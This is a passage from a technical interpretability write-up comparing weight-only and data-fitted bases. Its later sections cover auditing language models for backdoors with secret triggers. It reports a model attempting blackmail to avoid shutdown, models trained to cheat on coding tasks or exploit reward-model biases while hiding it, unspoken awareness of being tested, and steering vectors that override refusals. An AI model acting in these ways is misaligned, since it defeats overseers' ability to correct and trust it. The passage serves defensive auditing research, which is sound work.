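The unembedding matrix has one row $w_k$ for each token $k$, and related tokens often have similar rows. He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves, instead of on activations. It approximates each row by a combination of a few shared directions $d_i$:

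$$w_k=\mu+\sum_i z_{k,i}\,d_i+r_k.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $z_{k,i}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in token $k$, and $r_k$ is the error. In the main experiments, each row could use at most 256 features from a dictionary 32 times as large as the activation. Unlike singular vectors, these features can outnumber the entries of the activation.

The dictionary can separate different meanings of the same token. In Qwen3.5-2B, insect features contributed more to the score of "bug" in a text about insects, while software features contributed more in a text about programs. He et al. tested this on 20 ambiguous words, using labelled examples to choose eight features for each meaning. With these features, they identified the right meaning in new texts with 90% accuracy, weighting each meaning equally, compared with 41% when the labels were shuffled.

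### The case for leaving data out

A weight-only basis ranks mechanisms by the size of their weights, regardless of how often the network uses them. In the toy network with outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-5)$, the sensitivity matrix missed $h_2$ when the fitting dataset contained only inputs A and B. Multiplying the weights together gives a strength of 1 for $h_1$, 2 for $h_2$ and 0 for $h_3$, so the analyst would rank $h_2$ first without having seen an input that activates it.

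For bilinear layers, the weights also give an error bound that holds for every input. If an analyst drops the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the output changes by at most $\varepsilon\|h\|^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and an activation of length 10, the error is at most 1. An error bound averaged over a fitting dataset doesn't limit the error on any single input. Pearce and colleagues mention bounds from weights as a possible source of better safety guarantees.

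The strongest practical example from Pearce and colleagues involves pixels near the edges of MNIST images, which fewer than 1% of the images use. The eigenvectors of a classifier trained without regularisation had distinctive patterns at these pixels. Pearce and colleagues used the patterns to construct masks by hand, confined to the edge pixels. Adding a mask to an image caused more errors than adding a randomly rearranged version of the mask. Analysing the weights therefore revealed a weakness that ordinary images rarely trigger.

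A gradient average over ordinary digits would have revealed part of this weakness. The gradient for pixel $i$ is $2\sum_jB_{ij}h_j$, which can be large even when pixel $i$ is dark, if $B$ links it to a pixel that is usually bright. But a link between two edge pixels would barely affect the average, because both are nearly always dark.

### How training puts data into the weights

If training gives large weights only to mechanisms that matter often, a weight-only basis could neglect rare mechanisms just as a gradient average does. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a relationship of this kind, the *neural feature ansatz*. It concerns a layer's *Gram matrix* $W^{\top}W$, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $W$. According to the ansatz, training makes this matrix proportional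 to the average gradient outer product over the training data:

$$W^{\top}W\;\propto\;\frac1n\sum_{x}\nabla f(h(x))\,\nabla f(h(x))^{\top}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's input, and the gradient is of the network's final output. Later versions raise the right-hand side to some power. If the ansatz held exactly, the singular vectors of $W$ would be a gradient-defined basis fitted to the training data.

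Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz only for special training procedures but found good agreement in practice. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was 0.97 or higher on all four tasks shown.

The weights also reflected accidental features of the training data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish trucks from planes after adding a small star to the corner of each picture, with a different colour for each class. The first-layer Gram matrix showed that the network relied entirely on the star. In a network that detected lipstick, both matrices emphasised the eyes. Replacing the eyes in test photographs lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, while replacing the lips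 lowered it by 4. A weight-only basis for either network would describe the network accurately, but its directions would come from the peculiarities of one dataset.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain where the agreement comes from. By the chain rule, the average gradient outer product at the layer's input is

$$S=W^{\top}K\,W,$$

where $K$ is the same average computed at the layer's output, $Wh$. For fixed weights, only $K$ depends on the dataset. If $K$ is the identity matrix, meaning that later layers are equally sensitive to every direction in $Wh$, then $S$ and $W^{\top}W$ are equal.

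In practice, the two matrices can agree well even when $K$ is far from the identity. In one of their networks, the eigenvalues of $K$ had a standard deviation 5.9 times their mean, yet the matrices' cosine similarity was 0.93. Replacing the eigenvectors of $K$ with random ones reduced the similarity to 0.53. Training had therefore aligned $W$ with the directions to which later layers were sensitive. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute this alignment to gradient descent, and note that its strength depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

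There is less direct evidence for large language models. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of weight matrices in pretrained transformers with those expected of random matrices. Where the two differ, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the principal components of the activations. This happens among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so dropping the smallest may discard something the network learned from data.

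### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the required power depends on depth. They prove that in a linear network with $L$ layers and suitable starting weights,

$$W_1^{\top}W_1=S^{1/L},$$

where $W_1$ is the first weight matrix. The eigenvectors are the same, but the power brings the eigenvalues closer together. With five layers, a direction whose mean squared effect is 0.00001 has a weight of 0.1 in the Gram matrix, compared with 1 for a direction whose effect is 1. Weak directions are therefore easier to find in the weights than in the average.

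The ansatz can fail completely in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues consider $f(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, with inputs spread evenly around zero. Each unit fires on half the inputs, and both fire on a quarter. The two matrices are

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gram matrix ranks all directions equally, but the sensitivity matrix puts (0.71, 0.71) first. No power of $S$ is proportional to the identity.

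Tansley and colleagues add a third hidden unit with input $h_1+h_2$ and an output weight of zero. The Gram matrix now has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which matches $S$ up to a factor of four. The unit has no effect on the output, so two networks that compute the same function can have different weight-only bases. Weight decay would shrink such a unit's input weights to zero, but networks trained without it could keep one.

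The most relevant failure involves rare inputs. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. Nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). With a probability of 1 in 100,000, each entry was instead 0, 1 or 2 at random.

On the common input, the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the average gradient outer product gives the direction $x_1+x_2$ a weight of 0.0008. On the rare inputs, the gradients for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are often 1 or 2, but these inputs occur so seldom that $x_3+x_4$ gets a weight of only about 0.00003, roughly 30 times less. The network's weights, however, mostly emphasise $x_3$ and $x_4$, because the term $x_3x_4$ has the larger coefficient. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.07.

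This supports weight-only bases, since the weights clearly showed a mechanism that barely appeared in the average. However, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained on the exact average loss over all possible inputs, for a million steps. A training sample of a few thousand inputs would probably have contained no rare ones. Nothing in training would then have led the network to learn $x_3x_4$, so its weights could not have revealed it.

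### What the weights inherit exactly

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derive a formula that is exact when training with weight decay has converged. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to $Wh_i$, and let $\lambda$ now be the strength of the weight decay. At convergence, the total gradient for $W$ is zero:

$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i h_i^{\top}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i\delta_i h_i^{\top}.$$

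Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ on the left gives their theorem, which writes the Gram matrix as a sum with one term for each training example:

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i\big(W^{\top}\delta_i\big)h_i^{\top}.$$

A basis computed from weights alone still depends on the training data. Each row of the converged $W$ is a weighted sum of the layer's training activations, so every input direction with a nonzero singular value lies in their span, and $W$ maps any direction orthogonal to that span to zero. This restriction is probably weak in a large model, whose training activations likely span the whole space, but the singular values still depend on the training examples and their losses. A rare example can contribute heavily if its loss gradient stays large.

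On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula generally matched the weights of converged networks better than the ansatz did. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the match was poor for most of training and improved sharply only near the end. The formula may therefore match language models' weights poorly, because developers usually stop training these models before the loss reaches a minimum.

### The distribution that a bilinear basis implies

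A weight-only basis also corresponds to an assumption about the inputs, even if the analyst never states one. Take the bilinear output $y=h^{\top}Bh$, where $B$ is symmetric. Its gradient is $2Bh$, so the sensitivity matrix is

$$S=\mathbb E\big[(2Bh)(2Bh)^{\top}\big]=4\,B\,\mathbb E[hh^{\top}]\,B.$$

If the entries of $h$ have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, then $\mathbb E[hh^{\top}]$ is the identity and $S=4B^2$. Each eigenvector of $B$ is then an eigenvector of $S$, with eigenvalue $4\lambda_i^2$, so the two methods rank directions in the same order. The weight-only basis is therefore the gradient-defined basis for white-noise inputs, which vary equally in every direction. However, squaring removes signs. For $y=h_1h_2$, the eigenvalues ½ and −½ become equal, so $S$ ranks all directions the same and no longer identifies the two eigenvectors of $B$.

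Other inputs give different directions. If $B$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). The table compares this eigenvector with the leading direction of $S$ for three datasets, each with mean zero.

| Variances of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Correlation | Sensitivity matrix | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | $\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 0) |
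| 1 and 9 | 0 | $\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&36\end{pmatrix}$ | (0, 1) |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | $\begin{pmatrix}16&6.4\\6.4&4\end{pmatrix}$ | (0.92, 0.40) |

White noise is useful for finding rare mechanisms because its support includes every possible activation. It varies the edge pixels of an image as much as the central ones, which is why edge-pixel patterns stood out in the eigenvectors of the digit classifier. But it also weights all directions equally, even those along which real activations don't vary. GPT-2's activations are very different from white noise, since their variance can lie almost entirely in two dimensions.

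Pearce and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. They attribute this to regularisation, but another effect may also contribute. In the formula, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel adds $\sigma^2$ times the identity to $\mathbb E[hh^{\top}]$, which brings the training inputs closer to those the basis implies.

In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the mean Jacobian weights each hidden unit by its firing rate. Decomposing the product of the two weight matrices, $W_2W_1$, implicitly assumes that these rates are equal, so it gives the same directions as the mean Jacobian on a dataset where all units fire equally often.

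### What counts as a step of equal length?

Singular vectors also depend on how the analyst measures the length of an activation. Suppose the next layer computes $y=h_1+h_2$. Its weight matrix is (1, 1), and its right singular vector is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

If we now multiply $h_1$ by 10 in the earlier layer and divide its weight by 10 in the next, the network computes exactly the same output, but the weight matrix becomes (0.1, 1). Its right singular vector is about (0.10, 1.00) in the new coordinates. Dividing the first entry by 10 converts this to the original coordinates, giving about (0.01, 1.00). The most sensitive direction has changed from an equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ to almost pure $h_2$.

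Real networks have this freedom. Multiplying the input weights of a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, an attention head's output depends only on the product of two of its matrices. The singular vectors of either matrix alone are therefore partly arbitrary, and it makes more sense to decompose the product. Weight decay removes some of the freedom by favouring the version with the smallest weights, but then the training procedure has chosen the scale.

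Rescaling the coordinates also changes the implied distribution, since white noise in one set of coordinates isn't white noise in another. An analyst could set the scale using the variance of real activations in each direction, as LIB does when it whitens them. That choice would be principled, but computing the variances requires a fitting dataset. The sensitivity matrix also depends on the choice of scale if the analyst doesn't whiten first, but a method that uses only weights can't use whitening, the most natural way to resolve the problem.

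### Connections that never matter in use

The weights show how strongly one unit could affect another, but not whether the conditions for that effect ever occur. If no input to the toy network raised $h_2$ above 5, the direction ranked first from the weights would have no effect on the network's behavior.

In a ReLU layer, the weights determine every part of the sensitivity matrix except how often each pair of units fires together. A method that uses only the weights has to make an assumption about these rates.

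Superposition makes the problem worse. Suppose a layer with two entries stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A unit in the next layer detects the first feature by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$. Its connections to the three features have strengths 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative connections serve no purpose and exist only because the layer has fewer entries than features.

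If the features never occur together, these connections have no effect. The second feature alone gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5)=0$, which is correct. If the first two features occur together, the same connection makes the unit output 0.5 instead of 1. The weights alone do not determine which case applies.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights* and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model's weights in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example. They developed attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a particular output, mainly to avoid interference weights. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies these weights in a small language model instead of a toy model. It notes that weights are attractive because they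 describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context.

According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a better set of features doesn't remove the problem. The paper's test uses the toy model of Olah and colleagues, which has 128 × 128 connections between features. The test ranks these connections by importance, sets all but the highest-ranked to zero and measures the loss. With the best ranking, the reduced model had a lower loss than the original, so some of the deleted connections had been harmful. Other ranking methods did poorly at separating interference from useful connections. The test judges connections by performance on data, since the loss depends on which inputs occur.

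Which features interfere also depends on the training data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes *alternating interference*, where one feature is present and can be mistaken for another that is absent, from *simultaneous interference*, where both are present and distort each other. Toy models tolerate a lot of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference, so features that rarely occur together tend to get overlapping directions. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 1 in 10,000, so handling that case badly adds little to the average loss.

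Features that often occur together can also overlap, and this overlap may be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes *constructive interference*, in which the overlap between two features' weight vectors mirrors their correlation in the data, so that each feature helps reconstruct the other. The same overlap in the weights can therefore be noise or useful structure, depending on how often the features occur together.

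Using ordinary text to identify and discard interference weights would make the basis depend on a fitting dataset again. A connection that never matters on that text could matter on an off-distribution input that combines two features for the first time. Keeping every connection avoids this risk but leaves many directions that no input uses.

Another option is to train transformers in which most weights are zero. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether a single weight in such a model has an understandable role. The test covers the full training distribution because a component can do different jobs on different subsets of inputs.

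### Text used for tuning and labelling

Even a method that starts from weights may use text to improve the result. The dictionary of He and colleagues is a clear example. Their training objective includes the error in reconstructing each unembedding row, but a small error in a row can cause a large error in a token's score if activations often point in the direction of the error. For a row error $r$, the mean squared error in the score is

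$$\mathbb E\big[(h^{\top}r)^2\big]=r^{\top}\,\mathbb E[hh^{\top}]\,r.$$

This is proportional to the ordinary squared error $\|r\|^2$ for every $r$ only if the activations resemble white noise. In practice, reconstructing the rows well doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are preserved. One dictionary for Gemma-4-E2B reproduced 83% of the variance in the rows, but a model using the reconstructed rows kept the same top token in only 33% of cases.

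He and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective, which penalises relative errors in the score of the model's top token. They computed this term on activations from 2,000 English passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using up to 128 positions per passage. The same passages also affected which rows the autoencoder trained on, because half of the sampling favoured tokens that often appeared among the model's eight most likely predictions. The other half was uniform. A Chinese token that never appeared among those predictions would have been sampled slightly more than half as often as under purely uniform sampling.

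The dictionary is thus independent of the text used to fit a lens, but not of all text. The second term may have had only a modest effect. In a run on Qwen3.5-9B that He and colleagues used to choose their training recipe, its weight rose to 0.001 after 70% of training. The English passages can't explain why the English and Chinese lenses produced different top tokens, since the dictionary isn't used to select them. But the passages could have affected how accurately the dictionary represented Chinese tokens, and so how often the two lenses seemed to share a dominant feature. Training a dictionary on the rows alone and repeating the comparison would test this.

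A dictionary's features also depend on choices unrelated to text, including the random seed, the size of the dictionary and how many features each row may use. He et al. trained three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B that differed only in their random seed, and used them to find groups of related tokens. The third dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens on which the other two agreed.

Bilinear layers can require data at an earlier step, when the analyst chooses the output direction needed to compute the eigenvectors. In a one-layer classifier, the analyst can use the unembedding row for a class. In deeper language models, Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on activations, and they acknowledge that these depend on a dataset. One such feature, in a six-layer model trained on children's stories, responded to negations such as "not" and made positive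 words more likely. Two eigenvectors approximated its activation with a correlation of 0.66. Although the eigenvectors were computed from the weights, the feature's direction came from data, and so did its label, which Pearce and colleagues based on the texts where the feature was most active.

Labels based on the unembedding matrix need no text, but like the output of the logit lens, they are less reliable for earlier layers. An analyst might get better labels for the singular vectors of an early weight matrix by multiplying the vectors by the mean Jacobian before applying the unembedding matrix, but would then have to choose a dataset for estimating the mean Jacobian.

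### Which dependence is removed

A basis computed from weights alone does not depend on a fitting dataset. The same decomposition of the same weights gives the same directions, up to ties, and a mechanism can appear in the basis even if no one has found an input that activates it. The directions still depend on the training data, because the weights were learned from it. Their ranking also depends on the scale of the coordinates, which amounts to an assumption about how activations vary.

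A mechanism with large weights will rank high in a weight-only basis even if it operates on only one input in 100,000, as in the experiment by Boix-Adsera and colleagues. But connections that never operate can rank just as high, and telling them apart from rare mechanisms requires either inputs or an assumption about which inputs are possible.

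## What can such a basis tell an auditor about behaviour on rare inputs?

Suppose a language model refuses dangerous requests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers call a hidden rule like this a *backdoor*, and the phrase its *trigger*. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger fits a basis on ordinary text and looks for signs of a problem. That text probably doesn't contain the trigger.

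### How often a sample misses the trigger

If a share $p$ of prompts contain the trigger and the auditor draws $n$ prompts independently, the chance that none of them contains it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts misses it about 90% of the time, and a sample of 100 misses it 99% of the time. The auditor needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. At the speed that He and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-9B, fitting a J-lens on that many would take about 3,300 hours on one graphics processor, or four and a half months. Someone who plants a backdoor can also choose as its trigger a random string that no sample of ordinary text will contain.

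Even if the sample includes the trigger once, the auditor's cut-off may exclude its direction. Suppose the auditor keeps directions with a mean squared effect above 0.01, and one prompt in a sample of 1,000 contains the trigger. A direction that has an effect only on that prompt enters a basis built from the sensitivity matrix if its effect there exceeds $\sqrt{0.01/0.001}$, or about 3.2. For the mean Jacobian, the equivalent cut-off is a singular value of 0.1, so the effect would have to exceed $0.1/0.001=100$. Both figures assume that the direction and its effects don't overlap with other directions and their effects.

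The trigger's weight can be even smaller in a J-lens, which averages over pairs of token positions. If the trigger is a single token at the tenth position of a 128-token prompt, it occupies the earlier position in only 119 of the prompt's 8,256 pairs. Those pairs make up about 0.0014% of an average over 1,000 prompts. The share is larger if the trigger also changes the Jacobians at later positions.

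### A missing direction or a missing input

An audit can fail because the basis lacks the relevant direction, or because the auditor never runs an input that activates it. Both failures can occur in the three-input toy network. Its activations are (−1, 0, −40) at input B and (−1, 6, 40) at input C, and its second output is 0 at B and 2 at C. If the basis contains only $h_1$, both inputs have the coordinate −1, so an auditor who runs C sees nothing unusual. Adding $h_2$ to the basis doesn't help an auditor who runs only A and B, because $h_2=0$ at both inputs and the auditor never sees what happens when $h_2$ exceeds 5.

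A broader fitting dataset or a weight-only basis may supply a direction that the original basis lacks, but neither identifies the text that would activate it. The auditor still has to find such text or imitate its effect by changing the activation directly.

The J-lens rarely lacks a direction, but its labels can fail. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a plan may not appear clearly if no single token names its key concept, and that a well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space.

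A rare input can lead to behaviour that involves common concepts. A model that complies with a dangerous request only after a secret phrase may represent danger or secrecy as it does on other inputs. A basis fitted on ordinary text could then reveal this behaviour, provided the auditor runs the model on an input containing the phrase.

### Audits of models that misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with their J-lens. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown announcement.

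The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, suggests that part of this change may occur because removing the directions stops the model from writing words like "test", which affects what it does next. The reviewer still expects some real effect.

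Gurnee and colleagues then examined two models that other teams had trained to misbehave. The first was trained on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat in practice. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in longer coding tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, made each response begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten at that point. These words appeared often in the cheating model and almost never in a comparison model. On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an auditor who had tried only general questions would have missed it.

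The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this aim. At the start of its responses, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words, even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. The same lens showed neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the second model.

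Neither model had a rare trigger, since the first misbehaved across a broad class of tasks and the second showed signs of its aim almost everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues also knew what each model had learned, which made it easier to choose which words to count. The reviewer found the second result very impressive but thought the first kind of misalignment was probably easy to detect. The reviewer also doubted how far the second result would carry over to other models, because training a model on a narrow behaviour may keep related concepts active all the time.

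A lens fitted before a model acquires a new behaviour can still be informative afterwards. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fitted a lens on an original model using a small, general set of texts. They then applied it to versions they had fine-tuned on documents presenting false facts as true, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output. The count was high when the original model processed a false fact. It was low when a fine-tuned model processed the false fact it had learned, but remained high for other false facts. These other facts served as a useful control, showing that the lens could still detect disbelief after fine-tuning.

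### How reliable is the detection?

An auditor's hardest cases are those where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple detector of such cases by comparing the J-lens scores of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. They applied it to transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and compared it with a tool that translates activations into sentences. That tool had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test.

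The reported *AUC* is 0.853, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged position gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Even a good AUC can mean many false alarms when the target is rare. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that caught 77% of the flagged positions would also catch 23% of the others, giving about 150 correct detections and more than 21,000 false alarms.

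The flags also came from another interpretability method, which could be wrong. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a more direct label in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the evaluation out of its reasoning. Telling the model it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1% on every dataset where they tried it.

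They then tested whether three kinds of method could predict the symbol from earlier activations. Linear probes use a direction to separate two groups of activations, and activation oracles are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The researchers built every method on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the median AUC over four benchmarks, measured just before the model began to reason.

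| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| J-lens, Anthropic's readout | 0.531 |
| J-lens, best of 22 readouts | 0.717 |
| Linear probes, best of ten | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle, best readout | 0.632 |

The 0.717 is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best readout by its scores on these same benchmarks. That readout's AUC was 0.821 on real user conversations but 0.516, no better than guessing, on prompts with cues that suggest a test. Its score of 0.777 on a third benchmark is hard to interpret, because each prompt's first word almost completely predicted the symbol.

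This is strong evidence against relying on the J-lens to detect unspoken awareness, but weaker evidence about why it fails. The symbol mostly followed the format of exam-style questions, and words such as "fictional" may describe that format poorly. Donnelly and colleagues also didn't vary the fitting dataset, so their results don't show whether a different one would have helped.

Before this test, the reviewer had similarly predicted that the J-lens would miss important things and produce many false positives. The review recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. If the lens output suggested test awareness during an actual evaluation, the reviewer would consider it moderately more likely that the model was aware of the test without saying so.

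Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the lens and asked it to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well as an agent with the sentence-producing tool, even though the reference answers came from that tool. On a transcript about exploiting a scoring rule, it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the other agent scored 10. The lens had shown "reward", but the agent could not tell from single words whether the model knew that its answer would earn one.

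### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor can look for a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, so the trigger doesn't have to appear in a fitting dataset. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and take the singular value decomposition of the difference:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}.$$

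The leading vectors $u_i$ are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. If fine-tuning installed the backdoor, some of these directions should carry it, even if the trigger rarely occurs in use. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with activations from ordinary conversations. They flag any new input with a token whose similarity falls outside that range, then widen the range to include the new value.

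The method worked well on models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and had probably widened the range the monitor treats as normal. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other words. Unlike a gradient-defined basis, which suffers when the trigger is absent from the fitting dataset, this monitor suffers when the trigger is present in the calibration data.

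In one backdoored model, a single direction from the weight difference cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest, and finding it required no triggered prompts. PCA also separated them when its sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10.

The monitor still needs many ordinary prompts to keep the false alarm rate low. If they come in random order, the $n$-th prompt has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 prompts, though the actual rate may fall that low much sooner.

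The method also needs the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model. A backdoor already present in the base model would not appear in the difference between the two models' weights. Zhong and Raghunathan also note that an open-ended search of recorded conversations can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

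### Searching from a single prompt

Other researchers try to produce hidden behaviour without finding the input that would normally cause it. Andrew Mack's method starts from one prompt and searches for a vector that, when added at an early layer, changes later activations as much as possible. According to Mack, the resulting vectors could override safety training and bring out backdoored behaviour. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up by Mack and Turner, trains a small network to approximate how changes at one layer affect a layer ten or more layers later. Each of the small network's input directions can then serve as a vector to add. If the small network is linear and the changes are small, the best approximation is the Jacobian.

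*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* computes the Jacobian between two layers at a single prompt and adds its singular vectors to the activation. *Power Steering*, a post about the same method, describes it as a local linear approximation to Mack's search. The two methods performed similarly when judged by the first token of the response. Mack's did slightly better on full responses, but the Jacobian method took a fraction of the computation. Some vectors computed from one prompt about a phishing email stopped the model from refusing, and these also worked for some other kinds of harmful request. Useful vectors were easiest to find on prompts where the model faced a clear choice between courses of action.

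These methods need no representative sample, but they depend heavily on the chosen prompt. At input A in the toy network, the Jacobian is zero along $h_2$, so its singular vectors with nonzero singular values don't include that direction. But a step of 12 along $h_2$ changes the second output by 14, while the same step along $h_1$ changes the first output by 12. A search over large changes could therefore find $h_2$, but it might miss it if it follows gradients from a point where the slope is zero.

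A vector that produces bad behaviour when added to an activation shows that the model is capable of that behaviour. This gives the auditor a reason to look for real text that moves the activation as far in the same direction, but it isn't evidence that such text exists.

### Estimating how rare a behaviour is

An auditor may already know which output to worry about and want to know how often it occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare ways to estimate this when the output is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. One approach is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the output, then corrects for the bias. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$,

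$$P(\text{output})=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1(x\text{ gives the output})\right].$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the input produces the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, and the model gives the output exactly when the trigger is present. If the auditor draws triggered prompts half the time, each one has weight $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The average over all draws is then 0.0001, the correct probability.

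The other approach fits a simple distribution to what happens inside the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the distribution's tail. Importance sampling was more accurate on two small transformers. On the first, its two versions had average errors of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 for the better extrapolation method. On the second, both versions had an error of 3.2, compared with 4.9 for extrapolation. A constant guess had errors of 6.5 and 6.9. Extrapolation seems especially risky for a backdoor, because the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs may not reveal what it does when the trigger appears.

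*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead samples progressively rarer events in activation space, which avoids the difficulty of searching through discrete text. It distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. A clever search might find a failure within minutes even if ordinary users would meet it only once in a billion prompts.

All these estimates require the auditor to specify an output and a distribution of inputs. The table compares these requirements with those of the other methods.

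| Approach | What the auditor needs | How a rare trigger can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-defined basis | Gradients and a fitting dataset | The basis lacks its direction, or the auditor never runs it |
| Weight difference | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and ordinary conversations | It never appears in the monitored inputs, or its words are common |
| Jacobian at one prompt | Gradients and a suitable prompt | Its direction has no first-order effect at that prompt |
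| Probability of a rare output | A specified output and a distribution of inputs | The sampler never gets near it, or the auditor asks about the wrong output |

### A procedure for auditors

An auditor who wants to use a gradient-defined basis can check how far the results depend on the fitting dataset:

1. **Refit on different kinds of data.** Fit the basis separately on web text, code, conversations and any other language that the model will use. For each kind, fit it on at least two samples that share no texts. Keep the target layer, excluded positions and number of prompts the same.
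2. **Compare the overlaps.** Calculate the subspace overlap between samples of the same kind, then between samples of different kinds. If two code samples overlap by 0.93 and code overlaps with web text by 0.91, the kind of data hardly matters. If the second figure is 0.60, it matters a great deal. The comparison that He and colleagues made between same-language and cross-language lenses is a good model, although they compared top words instead of subspaces.
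3. **Measure what the basis leaves out.** Compute the outside share for each suspicious input and compare it with the outside shares of held-out ordinary inputs. With a threshold that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed, about 50 in every 1,000 harmless inputs will look unusual by chance. For inputs far above the threshold, examine the input's own Jacobian.
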